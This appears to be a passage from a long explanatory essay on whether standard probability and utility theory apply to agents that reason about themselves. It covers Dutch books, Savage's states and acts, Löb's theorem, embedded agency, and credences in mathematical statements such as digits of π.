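# Whether standard probability and utility theory apply to an agent reasoning about itself

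## What standard probability and utility theory assume about the agent

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose between actions when it is uncertain of their outcomes. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. The standard theory has two parts. Probability theory constrains how confident the agent may be in one claim given its confidence in others. Utility theory specifies how the agent should rank uncertain prospects given how much it values their possible outcomes. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti, John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and Leonard Savage built most of this theory between 1926 and 1954. In their examples, the agent is uncertain about things outside itself, such as a coin, a lottery or an egg that may be rotten.

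Some agents also have to reason about themselves. A mathematician wonders how likely it is that a conjecture follows from axioms she already accepts. A smoker tries to predict whether he will keep tonight's resolution, or considers a treatment that would change what he wants. Whether the standard theory still applies in such cases depends on what it assumes about the agent, and many of those assumptions are implicit in its definitions.

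### Credences and bets

A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Rational credences, on the standard view, obey three axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives in roughly this form:

- P(A) lies between 0 and 1 for every claim A.
- If A is a tautology, P(A) = 1.
- If A and B cannot both be true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

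A tautology is a sentence that is true by its form alone, such as "it is raining or it is not". Its two halves exclude each other, so the axioms imply that P(A) + P(not-A) = 1. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is defined as P(A and B) divided by P(B). An agent that learns B and nothing else should change its credence in A to its old P(A | B), a rule philosophers call conditionalization.

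Some writers extend the axiom about tautologies to every logical truth, or even every necessary truth. The axiom's scope determines how much an agent must know to count as rational.

The best-known argument for obeying the probability axioms is based on betting. Suppose an agent with credence q in a claim regards q as a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays 1.00 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. If the agent has a credence of 0.6 in A and also 0.6 in not-A, a bookmaker can sell it both tickets for a total of 1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the agent loses 0.20 whether or not A is true.

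| | A is true | A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the two tickets | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Ticket on A pays | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ticket on not-A pays | 0 | 1.00 |
| Net result | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Each ticket is fair by the agent's own credences. The ticket on A gains 0.40 with credence 0.6 and loses 0.60 with credence 0.4, so its expected gain is zero. Together, the two tickets lose 0.20 whatever happens. If the credences had been 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from the agent for 0.80 and collected 1.00.

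A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. Credences are coherent if they don't leave an agent open to a Dutch book, and incoherent otherwise, a usage that goes back to de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937). By the Dutch book theorem, any credences that violate the axioms allow a Dutch book. R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny each proved the converse in 1955, that credences obeying the axioms allow none, provided the bettor may place only finitely many bets. So credences are coherent exactly when they obey the axioms.

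The argument from that theorem to a duty to obey the axioms is weaker. An incoherent agent can refuse to bet. It might also meet someone who offers it bets that guarantee it a gain, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a "Czech book". Hájek repairs the argument by assuming that the agent accepts every bet it considers fair or better than fair, which restores the asymmetry between coherent and incoherent agents. Many defenders of the argument, including Ramsey and de Finetti, took the sure loss as a sign of a kind of inconsistency in the agent's opinions.

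Logical truths cause more trouble for the betting argument. Suppose an agent has credence 0.9 in a theorem whose proof nobody has found. It will sell for 0.90 a ticket that is bound to pay 1.00, so it is certain to lose 0.10, though neither the agent nor the bookmaker may be in a position to know this. No general procedure exists for deciding whether a sentence is a logical truth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, an agent with no idea about such a sentence might quite reasonably have a credence of 0.5 in it, yet by the betting argument that agent is still irrational.

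### Utilities, states and acts

Utilities are numbers that stand for how much an agent wants each thing that might happen. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has the example of a hungry person who finds a mushroom, with credence 0.8 that it is an edible paddy straw and 0.2 that it is a death cap. A good meal has utility +1, hunger −1 and death −100. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it may lead to, each weighted by the credence in the circumstances that would produce it:

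EU(act) = Σ P(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

Eating has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, and not eating has an expected utility of −1. The standard rule is to choose an act with the highest expected utility, so the person should stay hungry. With these utilities, eating has the higher expected utility only if the person's credence that the mushroom is a paddy straw is above 99/101, or about 0.98.

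The terms in that formula come from Savage. A state is a way the world might be, described in enough detail to include everything relevant. An outcome (Savage's word is "consequence") is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function from states to outcomes, so specifying an act means listing what it would lead to in each state. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (second edition, 1972; first published 1954) illustrates these terms with a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, that may be bad.

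| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

If the cook is also unsure whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, Savage adds columns for further states until every cell of the table contains a definite consequence. The cook is then uncertain only about which state is actual, and assigns utility only to consequences.

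The states (columns) must be independent of the acts (rows). Suppose a student deciding whether to study draws up a table with the states "I pass" and "I fail". Studying affects which state occurs, so the table is misleading: not studying looks better in both columns because it is more fun. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2025), make the same point with a smoker who sorts states by length of life. Under Savage's theory, the smoker should instead use states such as "my body tolerates tobacco", which smoking does not alter. According to the sure-thing principle, one of Savage's central axioms, if two acts have the same outcome in some state, that outcome should not influence the choice between them. This is plausible only if the acts do not make the states more or less likely.

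### What the representation theorems establish

Two theorems explain why anyone would expect an agent to have utilities in the first place. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's, from 1944, concerns lotteries with stated chances. It starts from four conditions on preferences:

- The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Its comparisons never run in a circle.
- If B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
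- Swapping a prize for a better one, with the rest of the lottery unchanged, never makes the lottery worse.

An agent meets these conditions if and only if it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Only the zero point and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary. For example, someone might like a holiday in Cardiff best and one in Amsterdam least, and be indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, or 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

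Savage's theorem does not require stated chances. If preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, there is exactly one probability function over states, and one utility function (again up to the choice of zero and unit), such that the agent prefers acts with higher expected utility. One can therefore infer both the agent's beliefs and its desires from its preferences. However, the agent must have preferences over every function from states to outcomes, including the absurd one that produces a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Richard Jeffrey's rival theory avoids this requirement by assigning value to propositions and treating acts as propositions.

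Neither theorem specifies what an agent should want. They show that a rational agent's preferences fit some set of numbers, but not that the agent represents those numbers internally. Critics dispute the theorems' conditions, and in experiments that Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, many people violate the condition about swapping prizes. These problems arise for any agent, including one that never thinks about itself.

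### Five assumptions

For a self-reasoning agent, the definitions' assumptions about the agent matter more. There are at least five.

1. *The agent knows all logical consequences of what it knows.* Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and it follows from the axioms once they demand credence 1 in every logical truth. Schwarz offers a reader of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, with ten seconds to answer. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that the reader already accepts, so the reader should be confident of it. Savage saw the oddity too. The decimal expansion of π appears in a list of things a person might be uncertain about, with the remark that hard enough thinking would settle it.

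2. *Its beliefs do not affect what they are about.* States are features of the world that the agent does not control, and a credence merely registers how likely they are. A patient whose confidence of recovering speeds the recovery breaks this assumption, because the credence helps to determine which state is the true one.

3. *Its acts are options, and not events that it predicts.* Credences in the formula attach to states. The act is whatever the agent picks, and the formula has no place for the agent's credence that it will pick it.

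4. *Its utility function is fixed.* One function u scores every outcome of every act. Savage's agent also makes a single decision, on a policy that covers all contingencies ("break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast"), so no later self with other tastes ever comes into it.

5. *Thinking is free.* Nothing in the formula charges the agent for working the formula out. Savage conceded that to choose one policy for a whole life in this way would be "utterly ridiculous", and that nobody could even plan a picnic or play chess so. The advice was to apply the theory to "small worlds", artificially narrow problems, though Savage could give no general rule for choosing them.

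A good reply to the complaint about computation is that the rule of maximizing expected utility specifies which act to choose, not how to arrive at it, so habit or instinct may do perfectly well. But the ideal agent of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* can skip the calculation only because it is already certain of everything its evidence entails, so the fifth assumption depends on the first. For an agent without that certainty, the computational burden is real. Full credences over just 50 logically independent propositions require a probability for each of 2^50 combinations, about 1.1 quadrillion numbers. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which argues that agents who avoid self-defeating choices will look like expected utility maximizers, acknowledges that perfect coherence usually takes more computation than is feasible.

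One can also defend the assumptions as an ideal that real agents approach as they become more intelligent. This defense works fairly well for the assumptions that the agent is omniscient and that thinking takes no time or effort. It works much less well for the other three, because a patient whose confidence helps them recover is no less rational for it, and becoming more intelligent does not stop an agent from being able to change its own goals.

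### Proofs about proofs

An agent that is not logically omniscient has to find out what follows from what, and proof is the clearest way to do so. If it reasons about its own reasoning, it will want to prove things about what it can prove. Logicians found a firm limit on such proofs between 1931 and 1955.

A formal theory consists of an exact language, a set of axioms and rules of inference, all explicit enough that a machine could check any step of a proof. The usual example is Peano arithmetic. Its axioms describe zero, the step from each whole number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include induction, the principle that if a property holds for zero, and holds for the next number whenever it holds for a given number, then it holds for every whole number. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. A sentence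 S is provable, or "the theory proves S", if some proof ends with S.

Peano arithmetic is about numbers, but in 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to use it to express claims about sentences indirectly, by giving each sentence and each proof a code number. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation, and "S is provable" becomes the claim that some number codes a proof of S. Logicians abbreviate this claim as □S.

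With code numbers, a sentence can refer to itself without the word "this". For example, the formula "the sentence you get by putting the number x into the blank of formula number x is not provable" has a blank, x, and a code number of its own, say 1,000. Putting 1,000 into the blank gives "the sentence you get by putting the number 1,000 into the blank of formula number 1,000 is not provable". Since formula number 1,000 is the original formula, the sentence described is this same sentence. The construction also works if "not provable" is replaced with any other property that arithmetic can express.

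Anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic will accept the claim □S → S, "if S is provable, then S", for every S. But Martin Löb proved in 1955 that Peano arithmetic proves this claim only when it also proves S. The same holds for other theories of this kind.

The argument requires three facts about provability. If the theory proves X, it also proves □X, since checking a proof is a calculation one can do inside the theory. The theory also proves that Y is provable whenever "if X then Y" and X are both provable. Finally, it proves □X → □□X, which is the first fact restated within the theory. Now suppose the theory proves □S → S, and let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L is provable, then S".

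1. Reason inside the theory, and assume □L. Then "if L is provable, then S" is provable, because L is equivalent to it.
2. By the third fact □L is provable too, so S is provable. This establishes □L → □S.
3. Add the supposition □S → S, and the result is □L → S.
4. But □L → S is just what L amounts to, so the theory has proved L.
5. By the first fact it therefore proves □L, and from □L and □L → S it proves S.

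Let S be the falsehood 0 = 1. Then □S → S means that the theory has no proof of 0 = 1, and so is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proved this would also prove 0 = 1, so a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel had already shown this in 1931. A stronger theory can vouch only for the weaker one. For example, standard set theory proves that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true, but Löb's theorem also applies to set theory.

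## Checking whether those assumptions hold for an agent inside its own world

All five assumptions hold for someone playing a video game. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes such a player, Alexei. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pictures. He may not know which game he is playing, but he can hold every possible game in his head and knows how each would respond to any series of presses. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game and no button changes his brain.

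Emmy, their other character, is inside the world she is trying to affect. Demski and Garrabrant call her an embedded agent and list four features that set her apart from Alexei:

- She has no well-defined channels for input and output.
- She is smaller than her world, so she can't store a complete model of it, which would have to contain a complete model of her.
- She can reason about herself and improve herself.
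- She consists of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

These features overlap. Emmy can improve herself because she has parts to change. A world much larger than her may contain copies of her, and then it is unclear where her outputs end.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that the standard theories of rational choice describe Alexei. Their main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. At each step, AIXI sends its environment an action and receives an observation and a reward. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it assigns a probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. But no program can carry out AIXI's calculations, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI.

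Older decision theory has the same picture, though less explicitly. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* informally defines a state as the "external circumstances" that determine which choice would lead to which outcome. In its example, a rescuer must decide which mine shaft to block. The states are the places where the miners might be, and they include nothing about the rescuer.

Savage held that the theory applies only to small worlds, which is a related but different limit. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains it with two proverbs that Savage quoted. In a small world one can always look before one leaps, while in a large world one cannot cross some bridges before coming to them. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) says that looking before leaping requires the agent to go through every possible course of future events, ask what it would believe after each,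 and adjust the answers until they are consistent. He compares people who skip this process to surveyors who use Euclid's geometry on a round Earth. The angles of a small triangle add up to almost exactly 180 degrees, but those of a large one add up to more.

An agent that expects to become smarter can't do all this looking in advance, so its world is large in Savage's sense. But a small world can also contain the agent. Someone choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill faces a very small world, and Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent able to predict its own choice can run into trouble even there. Size alone is therefore a poor test of whether the theory applies, and it is better to check the assumptions one at a time.

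### Five things to check

| Assumption | What breaks it | What the breakdown looks like |
|---|---|---|
| The agent knows all logical consequences | It is too small to work them out | Its credences keep swinging as proofs come in, and better-informed bettors can exploit it |
| Its beliefs do not affect what they are about | Something in the world responds to its beliefs or its reasoning | No belief stays accurate, or the agent would pay to be unable to follow its own calculation |
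| Its acts are options, not events it predicts | It can predict itself, or there are copies of it | A division by zero, or a state that varies with the act |
| Its utility function is fixed | It can change its goals, or the concepts behind them | Two rankings of the same act, or nothing left to rank |
| Thinking is free | Thinking takes time and energy | The best act changes while the agent is working it out |

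An agent's credences can swing forever when every hypothesis it takes seriously is false, but not from ordinary ignorance alone. Suppose an agent is sure that a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and gives each possibility a credence of 0.5, but the coin is fair. If the agent conditionalizes on each toss, its odds in favor of "60%" will be 1.5 to the power of d, where d is the number of heads so far minus the number of tails. Its credence in "60%" is 0.98 when heads are ten ahead and 0.02 when tails are ten ahead. As the tosses continue, both of these leads will keep recurring, so the agent will go back and forth between near-certainty in "60%" and near-certainty in "40%" indefinitely.

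An agent of limited size is in the same position with mathematics. Gödel's work implies that no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, such as arithmetic. If all of an agent's hypotheses are computable, then none of them is right about arithmetic. According to Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that simply conditionalizes on one proved theorem after another will have credences that oscillate wildly. It is also open to Dutch books. *Embedded World-Models*, an online version of part of the same work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares logic to a tree that never stops growing. A bettor who has explored branches that the agent hasn't reached can offer it bets that look fair but that it is certain to lose.

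The second assumption fails when the world contains something that reacts to the agent's beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a mapmaker who wants to show the final route of an unfinished road, but the construction crew reads the map and builds the road somewhere else. No map can be accurate, however much the mapmaker knows. The same problem can arise in games. If two players of rock-paper-scissors each predicted the other's move and played to beat it, their predictions could not both be right. Game theorists resolve this by having each player choose each move with probability 1/3, so that neither gains from knowing the other's strategy.

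The world can also react to how an agent reasons. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and can choose to show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by stating the probability he actually believes, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks.

Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, p is 0 and she loses nothing, so showing it seems best. But if Alice is someone who shows low cards, Bob will infer that any card she hides is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card. Her average loss will be 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob's credence will stay at 1/2 and she will lose 25 cents every time. So before the draw, Alice would pay up to 25 cents to make herself unable to show a low card. An agent that would pay to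 restrain its later self, even though its goals won't change, has good reason to suspect that its reasoning affects the world in some way other than through its actions.

The third assumption can fail whenever an agent knows its own workings. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own program knows what it will do, because its action is a logical consequence of the program. Suppose it is certain that it will take the ten-dollar bill, and it evaluates the five by calculating the probability of each outcome given that it takes the five. That is the probability that it takes the five and the outcome occurs, divided by the probability that it takes the five. Both are 0, so the result is 0/0, which is undefined. Giving up logical omniscience doesn't remove the problem, since an agent with ordinary powers of reasoning may also foresee its own choice.

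Savage's formula avoids the division by zero because it uses the unconditional probability of each state. But it requires states that don't depend on the act, and these may be hard to find. For example, two robots with the same program and the same experiences might each be deciding whether to cooperate with the other. A table with the columns "the other cooperates" and "the other doesn't" treats the other robot's choice as independent of the first robot's, but the two choices will match. One could say that each robot controls both choices, or only its own. Savage's theory takes the boundary between agent and world as given, so it can't determine which is right.

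An agent that can change its own goals has no single utility function to put in the formula. Its present function may rank a change last even if its future function would rank that change first. The fourth assumption can also fail less obviously, when an agent learns that the things it cares about are not part of the world as it now understands it. Demski and Garrabrant call this an ontological crisis. For example, if a believer whose only aim is to please a god loses the faith, none of the outcomes the believer wanted is possible any longer. The old utility function is unchanged, but it ranks all the remaining outcomes equally and so gives no guidance.

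The fifth assumption is wrong for a chess player with two minutes left on the clock. The position on the board stays the same while the player thinks, but a complicated move loses value every second because less time will be left to work out the moves after it.

### How well the standard theory can be defended

Demski and Garrabrant accept the usual reply that the theory is an ideal, not a procedure for choosing. They do not treat the impossibility of running AIXI as an objection to it, since a model nobody can run may still explain something that also happens in models people can run.

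An agent need not even be able to tell whether it is meeting the ideal. *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* starts from the fact that people sometimes misidentify their own credences, utilities and available acts, and so can misidentify what decision theory prescribes for them. It treats this as an opportunity, since a theory can base its guidance on facts the agent can't access.

An ideal is useful to limited agents if getting closer to it makes them do better. In one respect this is true of the standard theory. The coin agent above gave "60%" a credence of 1/2, so the probability it assigned to any series of tosses was at least half what it would have assigned if it had been sure of "60%". The same holds for "40%". In general, if the agent's initial credence in a hypothesis is π, the probability it assigns to what happens is at least π times the probability of the same events under the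 hypothesis. So even an agent whose hypotheses are all false will, over a long series, predict nearly as well as the best of them.

But this guarantee covers only predictions, and the existing proofs that AIXI chooses well all assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. When an agent becomes more logically informed by conditionalizing on theorems, its credences swing along the way rather than steadily approaching omniscience, so logical omniscience is less likely to be a harmless idealization than it first appears. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that embedded agents must solve different kinds of problems from the one AIXI solves. Alice's problem is an example, because approximating AIXI more closely still gives her no way to keep her card secret.

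Another defense is that rewriting oneself is an act with consequences like any other. *Naive Decision Theory*, a forum post by a user called snarles, proposes an AI whose only decision is which program of limited length to become. For each candidate program, the AI predicts the state of the universe in, say, ten billion years, accounting for any further rewriting the program would do. It then picks the program with the highest expected utility. Snarles asks why anything more sophisticated would be necessary.

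This is a strong proposal. It deals with Alice's problem because, before the draw, the program that always hides the card has an expected loss of 25 cents, while the program that shows low cards has an expected loss of 50 cents. Alice would therefore change herself into the program that always hides the card. The proposal also makes clear which utility function to use, since the agent evaluates everything with its original one.

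The strategy is difficult partly because it requires so much computation. There are about 7 × 10^240 possible programs of exactly 100 bytes. Even if the agent makes only a crude choice among ways of responding, the number of options grows quickly. An agent with two acts and ten possible observations has 1,024 policies to compare. One commenter accepted that the strategy would produce a stable maximizer of the original utility function, but objected that it is computationally impossible and hard to approximate. The original agent also has to do this work, and it wanted to rewrite itself because it was not clever enough.

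Another commenter, cousin_it, raised an objection that more computing power wouldn't remove. The proposal assumes an estimate of how good each program would be, but such an estimate can make itself true by influencing the choice. Suppose an alien intelligence predicts how the agent will reason and commits itself to a ruinous war unless it gets 99% of the agent's resources. The agent surrenders because it calculates that surrender is better than war, and the alien made the threat only because it could predict this. The post had excluded such cases by stipulating that no other agent in the universe can modify itself, but the general worry doesn't depend on aliens. Treating self-modification as an act specifies what the agent is choosing between, but not how it should estimate the results of choices it won't make.

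A third defense is to enlarge the state space to include the agent. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) did this for games by making each state of the world specify what every player does, including the player who is deciding. One of its examples is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or go straight. The first number in each cell is driver A's utility and the second is driver B's.

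| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose there are three equally likely states, one for each combination of actions except the crash, and each driver knows only his own action. If A swerves, he thinks B is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so his expected utility is 4, whereas going straight would give him 3.5. If A goes straight, he can infer that B swerves, so he gets 7 instead of the 6 he would get by swerving. The same is true of B, so both drivers maximize expected utility in every state, even though the state already determines what they do.

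This is an achievement, but it doesn't put the agent fully inside the model. The 3.5 is the average of 7 and 0, and the 0 is the utility of a crash, which happens in none of the three states. Aumann's definition evaluates the act that A doesn't take by changing A's act and keeping B's the same. That is reasonable for two separate drivers but wrong for two copies of one robot. Aumann explains that the model describes "the point of view of an outside observer", and that a player's own act is part of the state because the other players don't know it.

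The states must also be complete. If one player could be unsure how another sorts the possibilities, Aumann would divide the states more finely until no such doubt remained. An agent smaller than its world can't finish dividing them this way. Binmore notes that an agent seldom knows the correct state space even in a small world, and that in a large one it has to revise the space as it goes. Under his proposed rule for revising it, old events keep their probabilities and new ones get a range. If an agent knows that a third of the balls in an urn are red, and then learns that the rest may be white or black, its probability for white runs from 0 to 2/3. The standard theory would instead require a single number.

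*Naturalizing Decision Theory* (Herrmann, 2023) goes further than Aumann by modeling an agent who sees herself as both a decision-maker and part of the natural world. It gives formal conditions for when she regards something as under her control. Roughly, she does so when her credences in a set of alternatives track how desirable she finds them. Her own attitudes then determine the boundary between herself and the world, so it isn't fixed beforehand.

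Another doubt is whether "belief" and "preference" apply to such agents at all. In a 2012 forum exchange, one participant argued that expected utility is a piece of mathematics for labeling certain algorithms, and that we could equally well interpret the planet Saturn as an agent. The other replied that we can simply write such an agent down, for example an algorithm whose utility depends only on whether it outputs a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Whether it would output a proof is a question of fact, both on an idealized computer and on a real one. If its supposed goal predicts what it does, the skeptic has to explain where the argument fails. It might fail when the goals or the algorithm's place in its environment get complicated, or when the algorithm's reasoning gets hard.

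The reply is convincing about terminology, since a description that reliably predicts an algorithm's output is more useful than one that fits any planet. But it leaves the third possibility open. An algorithm is in Alexei's position when it runs on an idealized computer, and in Emmy's when it runs on a real machine that it can damage or reprogram. Emmy may well have beliefs and preferences, even if the standard rules for combining them sometimes give her bad guidance or no guidance.

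Proposals for generalizing those rules fall into two main families. One weakens coherence, for example by counting only Dutch books that a bettor could find with a limited amount of computation. The other takes account of either description complexity or computational complexity. Description complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, can be used to set the agent's initial credences. Computational complexity, the amount of computation needed to work out an answer, can be counted against the utility of working it out. The families overlap because limiting the bettor's computation is also a way to take account of computational complexity. Both mainly address the agent's small size, and neither by itself determines which goals an agent should use to judge a change to its goals.

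## Assigning a probability to a mathematical statement

Even a question in arithmetic can run an agent into the limits of its own size. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), Savage imagined a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox, but couldn't show it.

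### Why the axioms rule out 0.1

Let S be the sentence "the 10^20th decimal digit of π is 7", and let A be the axioms and definitions needed to calculate that digit. Suppose the agent is certain of A. The calculation is finite, so A entails either S or not-S. Suppose it entails S.

1. "A and not-S" is then a contradiction, so its credence must be 0.
2. A can be true together with S or together with not-S, and these exclude each other. So P(A) = P(A and S) + P(A and not-S).
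3. P(A) is 1 and the last term is 0, so P(A and S) = 1.
4. S can't be less probable than "A and S", so P(S) = 1.

If A entails not-S, the same steps give P(S) = 0. So a credence of 0.1 is wrong in both cases, but the agent can't tell whether it is too high or too low.

Logical omniscience enters at step 1. Even a weaker rule, which requires certainty only about sentences that a truth table can verify, is demanding. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, describes a student who has just learned truth tables and has to evaluate Peirce's law: if "if p implies q, then p" is true, then p is true. The law holds in all four rows of the table. Pettigrew finds nothing irrational in a student who starts out unsure and grows more confident with each row.

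For the digit of π, a probability of 0.1 also does well in practice. Among the first million decimals, 7 occurs 99,800 times. Suppose an agent paid 0.10 at each decimal for a ticket worth 1.00 if the digit is 7. It would spend 100,000 and collect 99,800. An agent certain that each digit was 7 would pay up to 1.00 per ticket and could lose 900,200.

The Brier score supports the same conclusion. It is the squared difference between a credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. With a credence of 0.1 in each of the ten possible digits, the scores add up to 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90. An agent that wants to obey the axioms without calculating has to pick one digit and be certain of it. Its total is 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong. If it is right one time in ten, its average total is 1.80, twice that of the agent that spreads its credence evenly.

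### Ways to permit the credence

The ten credences of 0.1 add up to 1, so they are consistent with each other and conflict only with arithmetic. Several philosophers and statisticians have looked for a principled way to allow such credences despite this conflict, but each solution has a drawback.

The statistician I. J. Good invented the "statistician's stooge", an assistant who knows the whole problem but tells the statistician only part of it. *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2012) examines this device using the sixth decimal digit of π. In a simple version, the stooge throws darts at random at a unit square containing a quarter circle of radius 1. The chance θ that a dart lands inside the quarter circle is π/4. The stooge tells the statistician only that θ is between 0 and 1, and how many darts have landed inside.

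If the statistician spreads credence evenly over the possible values of θ, the credence that the sixth decimal digit of 4θ is 2 starts at exactly 0.1. The statistician then updates it by ordinary conditionalization as the results come in. In the long run it approaches 1, because π = 3.141592... and the digit is in fact 2. The credences satisfy the probability axioms throughout.

However, throwing darts is a very slow way to learn the digit. After n throws, the typical error in the estimate of π is about 1.64/√n, so even a hundred trillion throws leave an error of around 0.16 millionths, which is barely small enough to identify the digit. Seven terms of a formula that John Machin found in 1706 are enough to calculate the same digit by hand.

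A deeper problem is that the statistician's credence is about θ, while the original question was about π. An agent that plays both parts knows that θ is π/4, and once it uses this knowledge, the axioms again require a credence of 0 or 1. The starting credence also depends on how the stooge disguises the question. Moving the decimal point of π five places and dropping the whole-number part leaves 0.265..., whose first digit is the one in question. Suppose the stooge describes that digit as the first nonzero digit of a number of unknown size. Benford's law says that low first digits are more common than high ones in many collections of such numbers, and a statistician who relies on it will start with a credence of about 0.18 that the digit is 2. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane were more interested in measuring how incoherent the agent's credences are than in hiding the incoherence.

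Ian Hacking's 1967 solution lets the agent keep the original question. A Dutch book must lose the agent money in every possible world, and Hacking counts only the "personally possible" worlds, which are those the agent hasn't yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other mental activity. Pettigrew develops this answer by arguing that it would be absurd to call someone irrational just because another choice turned out better in the actual world. It is also too harsh to do so because another choice is better in every logically possible world, if the person hasn't had the chance to work out which worlds those are.

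The agent that sells a ticket on an unproved theorem for 0.90 loses 0.10 in every logically possible world. But it hasn't ruled out a world in which the theorem is false, where it would keep the 0.90, so the bet is not a Dutch book by this standard. When the agent finds a proof, it rules out that world and conditionalizes on the ones that remain, as it would after seeing a coin land.

However, the standard can become very weak. The agent with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A lost 0.20 whatever happened. If it has never ruled out a world where A and not-A are both true, its credences now meet the standard, because in that world both of its tickets pay and it gains 0.80. Pettigrew's remedy uses a theorem, published by Good in 1967, that looking at free evidence before making a choice never lowers the choice's expected utility. Pettigrew applies it to evidence from reasoning. Ruling out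 a plain contradiction takes almost no effort, so failing to do it is hard to excuse, but computing a remote digit may not be worth the effort. An ideal agent with unlimited computing power is still required to be fully omniscient.

In 1983, Daniel Garber tried to explain how a long-known fact could support a new theory. Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known this for decades when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for it. Conditionalizing on a fact that already has a credence of 1 changes nothing, so the old observation could not have raised anyone's credence in the new theory. Garber's explanation was that Einstein had learned a logical fact, namely that the theory entails the shift.

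To represent this, Garber adds "T entails E" to the agent's language as an atom, a sentence without internal structure. The agent can then give it any credence from 0 to 1. Suppose a physicist has credence 0.3 in T, and thinks the entailment has probability 0.5 if T is true and 0.2 if T is false. The physicist's credence in the entailment is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29. Once the physicist derives E from T, the credence in T rises to 0.15/0.29, or about 0.52.

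Garber's only restriction on the new atoms is that E must be true if T and "T entails E" are both true. That isn't enough to make them mean entailment, since reading "T entails E" as "T and E are both true" also satisfies the restriction. The method also doesn't explain why the physicist should think the entailment more likely if the theory is true, although the whole increase in the theory's probability depends on this. The agent must still be logically omniscient about the enlarged language. Ten sentences have 90 possible entailments between them, which makes 100 atoms and about 10^30 combinations of truth values.

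Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) avoids such numbers by giving the agent credences in only a finite set of sentences. Those credences have to respect only the deductions the agent can carry out within the set. If the set contains ten sentences of the form "the digit is d" and the sentence that exactly one of them is true, the agent can assign 0.1 to each digit. Adding the axioms and every line of the calculation to the set would force the credence for each digit to be 0 or 1.

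This is probably the closest of these proposals to what people do, since nobody has opinions about every line of a calculation they haven't started. But the result depends entirely on the choice of set. The small set also permits a credence of 0.91 in 7 and 0.01 in each of the other digits, and the method gives no reason why that would be foolish.

### Credences that change by thinking

Good also proposed a different concept of probability, called dynamic probability, which can change through thought alone. He applied it to computer chess, where the rules already determine whether a position is won, but a program's estimate of its chances changes as it looks more moves ahead.

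An agent that wants to know whether 8,051 is prime can reasonably start with a credence of 0.11, because about one in nine numbers of that size is prime. It then tries dividing 8,051 by one prime after another. A natural rule is to multiply the credence by p/(p − 1) each time a prime p fails to divide the number.

| What the agent has worked out | Credence that 8,051 is prime |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.11 |
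| 2, 3, 5 and 7 do not divide it | 0.49 |
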